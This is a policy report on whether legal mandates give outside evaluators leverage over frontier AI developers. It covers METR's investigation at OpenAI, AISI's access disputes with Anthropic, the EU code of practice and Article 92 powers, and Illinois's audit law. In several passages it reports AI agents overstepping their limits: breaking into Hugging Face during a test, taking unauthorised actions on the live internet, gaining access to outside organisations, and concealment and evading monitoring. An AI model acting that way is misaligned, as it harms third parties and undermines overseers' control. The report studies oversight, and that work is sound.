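# Legal mandates for third-party evaluation of frontier AI models: do they give evaluators leverage?

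## How outside evaluators get access to frontier models, and how they lose it

In third-party evaluation of frontier AI, people from outside the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models examine those models and the companies themselves. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models before release. Outside evaluators repeat some of those tests, add others, and report what they find to the developer, to a government or to the public. Until recently they could do this only with the developer's permission, and that is still mostly the case. Legislators and regulators have begun to write rules for outside evaluation. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI that includes outside assessment, Illinois enacted an audit law in July 2026, and a US federal proposal would license private verifiers. The easiest way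 to judge what such rules could change is to compare them with the private arrangements that came before.

### Kinds of evaluation and kinds of evaluator

A *model evaluation* directly tests what a model can do, how it behaves, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on hacking exercises. Some were "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the solver proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of data, and others simulated attacks with many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on the puzzles and a significant improvement on the simulated attacks.

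A *compliance audit* checks whether a developer did what a law requires or what it promised in its own *frontier AI framework*, which is its written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk (the EU code's term is "safety and security framework"). A framework typically lists the capabilities that worry the company, such as help with biological weapons, and the precautions it will take at each level of capability. An audit and an evaluation of the same company can give opposite results. A company with a dangerous model can pass its audit by following a lax framework, while a company with a harmless model can fail because it skipped a step.

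*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that third-party auditors get deep and secure access to non-public information, so that they can rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. It argues that testing a model in isolation is not enough, because risk also depends on how a company protects its systems and makes decisions, and because a model can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it. This is still a proposal. Krywko noted in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that the field has no standard for a rigorous audit.

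Evaluators hope to influence the *release decision*, which is the developer's choice of whether, when and with what safeguards to make a model available or use it widely inside the company.

Evaluators differ in who pays them. METR, a US nonprofit, studies what models can do on their own and whether they stay within their instructions, while Apollo Research concentrates on deceptive behaviour. The US government runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British government runs AISI, which lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million of funding a year. Others are commercial firms such as Irregular, which Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) identifies as OpenAI's third-party safety partner. A firm that depends on developers' fees has a reason to keep them happy. Evaluators funded by public money or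 donations don't have that reason, but they still need developers to give them access to the model.

### What a voluntary arrangement contains

According to Brundage and colleagues, developers typically share non-public information with outsiders through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some arrangements are looser than a contract. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes "voluntary work" that began as consultations and grew into an ongoing partnership, with access to systems at various stages of development. The US government prefers memoranda of understanding. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and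 updated memoranda for Anthropic and OpenAI's 2024 partnerships.

Whatever form the access takes, the developer has more bargaining power than the evaluator over every practical term. They must agree on which version of the model to test, because an early snapshot may behave differently from the one customers get, and safeguards will hide capabilities that a test without them would reveal. They must also agree on how long the evaluator has, since a team with four days will run fewer experiments than a team with six weeks. They also settle which questions the evaluator will try to answer, what it must keep confidential, and whether the developer reads and edits the report before anyone else sees it. Once the engagement ends, the evaluator has to negotiate access to the next model from scratch, and a developer that disliked the last report breaks no agreement by not inviting the evaluator back.

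Developers have serious reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists the exposure of trade secrets and personal data, and notes that even ordinary query access can help an outsider extract training data, copy a model's abilities into a rival model, or get past its safeguards. Developers also have reasons to grant access. Government testers bring knowledge of cybersecurity and intelligence work that a company may lack, and a favourable outside report is more credible than the company's own claims. So evaluators have some *leverage*, meaning the ability to make a developer do something it would otherwise not do. But this kind of leverage is likely to be weakest when an evaluator has bad news, because the report is then worth least to the company.

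In January 2026 a British parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it for Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This secrecy makes the system hard to monitor from outside, because a developer can refuse access without the public knowing.

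### METR at OpenAI, July and August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the terms of that agreement in unusual detail.

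Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the work. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI twice invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts. The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned, and whether they hid what they were doing. Six resembled questions from METR's earlier proposal for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the other, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation and planned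 remedies.

METR had wanted a broader investigation than this six-day inquiry into seven questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's proposal included tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's planned countermeasures would fix the cause. METR conceded that an investigation on that scale could take weeks or months and that a narrower one would establish basic facts sooner.

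The investigators eventually read, largely with the help of AI agents, about 1,300 transcripts, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for further data but could not fetch it themselves. Nor could they put questions to the main model, which accounted for roughly 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not use it either. (It was a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, which is a good reason to count internal use as part of a release decision.)

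OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the engagement at a high level, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It allowed METR to publish at most thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report. METR states that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

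These terms probably did not distort the results on the seven questions much, since the findings were unflattering, OpenAI widened the data when asked, and METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. But METR says in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with companies, that it was conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that these considerations affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing. It stands by its substantive claims, but the prospect of losing future access had influenced the text before OpenAI redacted anything. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, writing under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and suggested that legislation should force companies to accept investigators after serious incidents, with access like that of the NTSB, the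 US agency that investigates air crashes.

### Anthropic and the UK institute, September to December 2026

METR got limited access, while AISI, a state body with far more money, for a time got none. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had, and that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic gave no public explanation. Five months earlier, AISI had found that the Mythos preview was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, but it could not compare the new model with that baseline before launch.

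AISI had also recently embarrassed Anthropic by reporting, on 4 August, that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's tests. No evidence has emerged that the report led to the refusal. British officials instead suspected that American companies were drifting towards the Trump administration's protectionism. In public the government said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The government had no legal power to compel access. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

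Anthropic still accepted outside scrutiny, but it was choosing which evaluator to admit and for what purpose. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) announced plans for METR to independently review the company's own incidents. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that on 9 September the company promised "wide-ranging access" to the institute that had reviewed OpenAI's incidents.

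Later that month, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

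The hold did not last. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) repeated a Telegraph report of 11 October that Washington had dropped the request. In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Stan (2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and was "very confident" of testing the latest models, but said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, drew on new pre-deployment testing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (iFeng Tech) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that the models tested included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

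The voluntary relationship broke down, and diplomacy restored it within about three months. The recovery is therefore weaker evidence that voluntary arrangements work for METR or Apollo Research, which cannot send a government minister to Washington.

### Five questions for a legal rule

A law that says "independent evaluation" may alter every one of these arrangements or none of them. Five questions bring out the difference.

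1. Who can secure entry? A rule might oblige the developer to admit an evaluator of its choice, oblige it to admit a particular one, or let a public authority send one in. Only the last two would have helped AISI in September, and even then a British rule could have collided with an American request.
2. Who sets the scope? If the law does not specify model versions, data, time and questions, the parties will settle them by contract, much as OpenAI and METR did.
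3. Who controls publication? Some redaction is reasonable, since a report can contain instructions for an attack; how far it should go is a matter of sharp dispute. A rule can also send the full text to a regulator and a shorter one to the public.
4. Who can replace the evaluator? Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Dismissal is the visible case. A developer that declines to renew achieves the same thing more quietly.
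5. What must follow a finding? An *adverse finding* is a result that points to a credible safety hazard or a material breach of the rules. The law may require nothing further, or a written reply, or notice to a regulator, or a delay to the release.

All five rest on a distinction that the word "mandatory" tends to obscure, between a duty the developer owes to a regulator and a right the evaluator itself holds. Most legal requirements of this kind create only the duty. Suppose a statute requires an annual outside assessment, and a developer promises an evaluator ten days with a model but allows only four. If the duty is owed only to the regulator, the evaluator can complain, and the regulator may investigate, fine the company or do nothing. Any claim of the evaluator's own comes from its contract, which the developer probably drafted. If the statute gives the evaluator a right to the access,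 it can go to court for the missing six days whether or not the regulator acts.

Either route can provide *standing*, used here broadly to mean a position secured by law that lets the evaluator or an authority act when the developer refuses access or ignores a finding. The regulator's route depends on the regulator's resources and will, and on how broad the legal duty is. For example, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in triggered no mandatory report because the law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

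A duty owed to a regulator can still help an evaluator indirectly. If the developer needs a signed assessment to comply with the law, the evaluator can refuse to sign until it has seen what it asked for. This threat is weaker the more quickly the developer can find someone else to sign.

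## What the EU code of practice requires of external evaluation

The European Union relies on duties that developers owe to a regulator. Its AI Act is binding law, but no article of the Act obliges a developer to hire an outside evaluator. That obligation comes from a voluntary code of practice under the Act, so its force depends on the code's legal relationship to the Act.

### From the AI Act to the code

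Article 55 of the Act applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the EU's name for the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and intrusion. The Act does not require outside testing. Recital 114, in the explanatory preamble, lists it as an option alongside internal testing, and Annex XI requires developers to describe any internal or external adversarial testing. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires the largest online platforms to undergo independent audits.

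The code turns these general duties into detailed commitments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. Of its three chapters, only Safety and Security deals with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that the code is a guide for demonstrating compliance, but that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it. A signatory that follows the whole code therefore has a good argument that it complies, but the regulator can still find that it does not.

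A developer that does not sign the code has the same duties under Article 55. It must show the Commission that it meets them by some other adequate means, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the code informs how the Commission judges the alternative. The Commission seems to lean towards the view that non-signatories also need an outside evaluator. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, calls the involvement of such evaluators "a key element" in assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and traces this to Article 55(1)(b). On that reading, a developer could not avoid outside testing by refusing to sign, but the provision does not mention evaluators, and a company could contest the reading in court.

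This matters most for Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. The first list of signatories, published that August, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which gave it the same evaluation commitments as the others. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work corresponds to the code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

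### When a developer must bring in an outsider

Appendix 3.5 of the chapter, which is available in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a signatory to ensure that qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. Every signatory must consider four such risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation) and any others it identifies. On this reading, a developer whose external evaluator tests only hacking ability still needs an external evaluation for biological weapons.

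The developer chooses the evaluator. The evaluator needs expertise in the risk, skill in testing models, and proper information security. It must also agree to protect commercially confidential information if it needs access to any. An evaluator is "independent external" if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for its management, and can reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. The definition covers any natural or legal person, so a government body such as the UK's AISI could presumably count.

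The duty to use external evaluators applies when the developer carries out a full risk assessment. A signatory must complete one before it places a model on the market. It must repeat the assessment if its reasons for thinking the model acceptable have materially weakened. It must also reassess its most capable models at least every six months, unless their capabilities and behaviour have not changed or it will release a more capable model in less than a month. It may reuse earlier work that is still valid. During training and internal use, the code requires only lighter tests, which need not involve external evaluators. This is a large gap, because the main model in the Hugging Face attack, a research model, might never have reached the stage at which Appendix 3.5 applies.

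A developer can also skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about it and have no reason to think it unsafe. The new model must score no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question. It must not create a materially different route to harm, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer makes the comparison itself and justifies it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

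Flagship models will rarely qualify for the exemption, because they usually beat their predecessors on those benchmarks, but smaller and cheaper models will qualify more often. A developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, and the reference model need not have had an outside evaluation itself. Once an exempt model has completed the rest of the assessment, it can apparently serve as the reference for the next one. Five releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could in principle reach the market without an outsider testing any of them. The chapter requires signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose, which would give a regulator good grounds to object, but someone at the AI Office would have to notice the pattern.

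The other exemption applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one, which is quite possible because so few exist. The developer must start the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, the developer can still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable and explain the failure to the AI Office.

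The test is whether the developer appointed an evaluator, and an appointment can fall through even when capable evaluators are available. Suppose a developer offers a contract with very broad secrecy terms and every credible evaluator turns it down. The developer could argue that it searched and failed, or even that the evaluators were unqualified because they would not agree to protect its confidential information. The AI Office could reject that argument, but Appendix 3.5 gives evaluators no procedure for challenging the terms before the release.

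### Access before and after release

The code gives evaluators a much broader scope of work than the law did before. Signatories must provide "adequate access, information, time, and other resources", which Appendix 3.4 explains in detail. Access includes, as appropriate, the model's written reasoning, its internal numerical states, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant training data and past test results where appropriate, and enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. By comparison, METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, though on a different task.

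The list repeatedly uses the qualifiers "adequate" and "as appropriate". The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, so a developer cannot take it to mean convenient. But the developer is the first to apply that definition, and the parties will still settle the details by contract. An evaluator that gets eight days can cite the appendix's example of 20 days in negotiations, but it cannot sue for the additional time.

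Measure 3.5 of the chapter requires a signatory, after release, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable model on the market, including the reasoning and the least safeguarded version. Models that count as similarly safe are exempt. The signatory must also publish criteria for assessing applications. Evaluators whom the developer did not seek out can therefore apply, although the developer still writes the criteria and decides how many to admit.

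The same measure protects good-faith testers. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" over testing or publication, which would rule out a lawsuit or a blocked account. In return, the evaluator must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use its findings as a threat. It must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which cannot let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as a finding that would itself materially increase the risk. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart in September 2026, so a finding published within the limit may already concern the previous model.

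Evaluators who work before release get no equivalent promise. Appendix 3.5 bars a developer from storing or analysing their test runs without permission, but it has no clause on retaliation and no deadline for publication, so their contract has to cover both. Measure 8.3 gives examples of a healthy attitude to risk, including not retaliating against people who pass information about systemic risks to the authorities. This example covers anyone who learned the information through work for the developer, which could include a contracted evaluator, but it only illustrates good practice. The chapter also does not stop a developer from declining to hire the same evaluator again, which is the kind of pressure METR described after its work at OpenAI.

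### What the AI Office receives

The code's main addition is to make signatories report on external evaluation to the AI Office, which has legal powers. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must write a Model Report for the Office, and several parts of the report concern outside evaluators. The signatory must explain why it chose them, and must either describe the access and resources it gave them or arrange for them to inform the Office directly. It must include any available reports by the evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements and the evaluators' control over publication. It must also state whether and how their input affected the decision to proceed.

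This gives an evaluator some indirect leverage. A developer that promised twenty days and allowed only four has to tell the AI Office, or let the evaluator do so. A developer that ignored a serious warning has to explain its decision to the AI Office, which can compare the explanation with the evaluator's report. Neither requirement applied when METR negotiated with OpenAI in July.

The timing weakens the effect. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the AI Office may have no chance to read it beforehand. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, with an interim version in the meantime. The interim version must include the developer's reasons for proceeding, and therefore its own account of how the evaluators influenced the decision. It need not include the evaluators'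 reports, so the AI Office may have only the developer's account for about three weeks after launch.

The public sees less, because a signatory must publish a summary of its Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it. Outsiders will often not know which evaluation satisfied Appendix 3.5, or whether the developer relied on an exemption.

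An adverse finding does not automatically stop a release. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory can proceed only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable, and it must take its evaluation results into account. If the risks are unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. These are real obligations, but the developer defines the risk levels and the criteria for acceptable risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers take positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these positions as decisions. GovAI finds a similar problem in biology, where differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make companies' results hard to compare.

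### How the duty changed in drafting

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, proposed that independent experts would test models before deployment and could also review the developer's evidence on risks and safeguards. By the third draft, in March 2025, external assessment was a separate commitment that would have required the developer to obtain an outside assessment of systemic risk, including model evaluation. The final text moved the duty to an appendix and limited it to model evaluation.

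Under the narrowed requirement, an outside evaluator can measure how much a model helps someone plan an attack. But the code no longer requires a broader review, in which an outsider would judge whether the developer was right to conclude from that measurement that the risk was acceptable.

The terms of access became firmer over the same eight months. The first draft was largely an outline, whereas the final text specifies which versions of the model evaluators should get, suggests a minimum period for most tests, and limits how long a developer can delay publication after release. The final duty is narrower than the one in the drafts, but it would be easier to enforce.

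### The Commission's own powers

The Commission does not have to rely on an evaluator that the developer hired. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The duties had applied for a year, but until then the Commission could not compel or punish anyone. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the new powers, which come from four articles of the Act.

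Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if the documents do not settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A scientific panel of independent experts, created by an EU regulation, supports enforcement and can alert the AI Office to a risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply, to mitigate a risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

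Article 101 enforces the other three by letting the Commission fine a developer that breaches its obligations, gives false or incomplete information, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

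An expert the Commission appoints under Article 92 is in a far stronger position than one a developer hires under the code. The developer cannot choose or dismiss the expert and can be fined for refusing access. The Commission sets the questions, and the findings go to a body that can restrict the model. The Commission keeps the two roles separate. Its June 2026 *Call for participants* for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators excludes the experts it may appoint itself.

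However, these powers belong to the Commission, so an evaluator that a developer has turned away cannot invoke Article 92. It can complain to the AI Office, which Yicai reports has opened a complaints tool for any person or organisation and a separate whistleblower channel for people who work with AI developers. The AI Office then decides whether to act.

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff in July. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit, and warned that the EU was losing specialists to AISI, which paid more and recruited faster. A team of 36 could probably run an occasional in-depth evaluation, but it could hardly test every major release, so for routine scrutiny the EU will depend on the evaluators that developers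 choose.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, described the earlier supervision as very cooperative and says the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its chapters in another way. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than thirty recipients. One set of questions covered the safety of the most advanced models and another copyright and transparency.

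The summer's incidents made these requests more urgent. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament as a member, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

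In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, "external evaluation" and the monitoring of how models are used. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient. The requests are probably the most useful development so far for evaluators, because they show that the regulator asks about external evaluation when it checks compliance.

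The same report says that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. A likely reason is that many of the Act's duties depend on a model reaching the EU market, while the main OpenAI model in the attack existed only for research. If that objection succeeds, models that companies use only internally will fall largely outside the Commission's powers, as they already fall largely outside Appendix 3.5.

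The only enforcement steps the Commission has made public so far are requests for information. It has disclosed no fine, no order to restrict a model and no evaluation under Article 92. Outside testing of signatories' models has continued. AISI published new results in December, but it did the testing under its own voluntary arrangements with the companies. The results do not show whether any developer also used the tests to meet its commitments under the code.

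The AI Office has proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented the proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July, and its October report on the workshop describes the proposal as its current view, open to change. A published score could make it harder for a developer to replace a demanding evaluator with a pliable one, since the developer must already explain its choice to the AI Office. But it would not protect an evaluator from losing a contract to another with the same score.

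The AI Office is also considering *embedded evaluation*, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. A workshop planned for January 2027 would involve independent evaluators instead. The Commission's *Call for participants: workshop on evaluations of GPAI models with systemic risk* (2026) asks how long embedded evaluators should stay, on what grounds a developer might redact their reports, and how to resolve disputes when an evaluator wants to widen its scope.

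## State audit laws in Illinois, California, New York and Virginia

Illinois requires an outside audit by statute, whereas the EU left external evaluation to a voluntary code. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the third state law on large AI developers' safety and transparency, after those of California and New York, and the first to require an independent audit every year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, so no company has yet been audited under the Act.

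### Who is covered and what the auditor checks

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies covered. A start-up with a very capable model and little revenue would not need an audit, but it would still have to publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.

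A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The framework must address ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, how it reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

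The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework duty and the rules on transparency reports, misleading statements and redactions. Since Section 10 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, the audit covers the company's promises as well as the state's requirements. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model, so DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) is misleading when it describes the law as requiring audits "of AI models". If a framework promises a biological weapons test before every major release, followed by a review by two senior managers, the auditor has to find out whether both took place. If the test was too easy to reveal anything, the auditor may criticise it but has no duty to run a better one.

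The developer also decides most of what it promises in its framework. It must describe its approach to third-party assessment, but that approach could be to use outsiders rarely. If the developer promises outside testing before each release, the auditor can check whether it happened and the state can enforce the promise. This may be the Act's most useful effect for evaluators such as METR. Their access would still depend on a company's promise, but the company could no longer break that promise unnoticed.

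The Illinois audit also covers a company's internal use of its models, which largely falls outside the EU code's duty to bring in external evaluators. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. If the Act had been in force in July 2026, an auditor could have asked whether OpenAI followed its own procedures for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, provided the models involved exceeded the computing threshold. The separate duty to report incidents would probably not have applied, because Illinois defines a "critical safety incident" about as narrowly as California does.

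### Choosing the auditor

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has worked with a few such people could qualify. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase borrowed from financial accounting, where professional bodies have spent decades writing the standards. Frontier AI has no equivalent standards, so the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide how thorough their audits are.

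Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's results. The Act does not define "financial interest". The term presumably covers shares, and it cannot cover the audit fee, since the Act permits payment. It is less clear whether it covers a large consulting contract or free computing credits like those METR used at OpenAI.

The Act has no rule on dismissing auditors or renewing their contracts, so a developer can change auditors every year without giving a reason or notifying the state. Although the developer cannot pay extra for a clean report, it can respond to a harsh one by hiring a different auditor the next year.

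### Access, and the penalty for refusing it

The Act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. This is a much stronger starting point than METR had at OpenAI, whose agreement excluded whole subjects from the investigation. But the clause does not mention models, so an auditor who wanted to query one directly would have to argue that this was reasonably necessary for checking compliance.

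The developer may impose security restrictions to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It can require the auditor to work on its premises and sign a confidentiality agreement, and it can forbid the auditor to take notes or to copy, keep or remove documents. Each restriction makes sense for some documents, such as a description of how the company guards its model weights. If a developer applied all of them to everything, the auditor would have to write a detailed report from memory. The Act's only limit on their combined effect is that the auditor must still get the necessary access.

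Confidentiality could also keep an auditor from approaching the state. The Act bars developers from making contracts that stop employees from disclosing dangers or violations to the authorities, but it protects only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside auditor is not normally a developer's employee, so an auditor who discovers something alarming may have to put it in the report and wait.

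It is unclear whether a developer can be fined for refusing an auditor access. Section 25 lists the violations that carry a civil penalty, and refusing access is not among them. The closest listed violation is failing to have an outsider carry out the audit "required by subsection (d)", the clause that creates the audit duty. A developer that admits no auditor at all plainly commits this violation. It is less clear whether a developer commits it by withholding important documents if it still obtains a signed report.

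The attorney general could argue that such an audit is not the one "required by subsection (d)", because the access rule is part of that subsection. The developer could reply that the legislature listed the punishable failures and left this one out. The attorney general's argument seems stronger, since an audit without the necessary materials would defeat the purpose of the clause. But the developer could also dispute whether the missing documents were "reasonably necessary". No court will have reason to settle either point before 2028.

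The auditor could not bring the case itself, because the Act creates no private right of action and only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Access is a duty that the developer owes to the state, even though the clause reads like a right of the auditor. The auditor's practical remedy is to refuse to sign, or to sign a report that lists what the developer withheld.

### What the public and the state receive

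The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real authority. It must disclose the audit's methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

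Because the audit report must disclose the kind of information reviewed, the auditor can use it to record a dispute over access. For example, the auditor could write there that "the developer did not provide the test logs for two of its four models." The attorney general would then know which documents to ask for.

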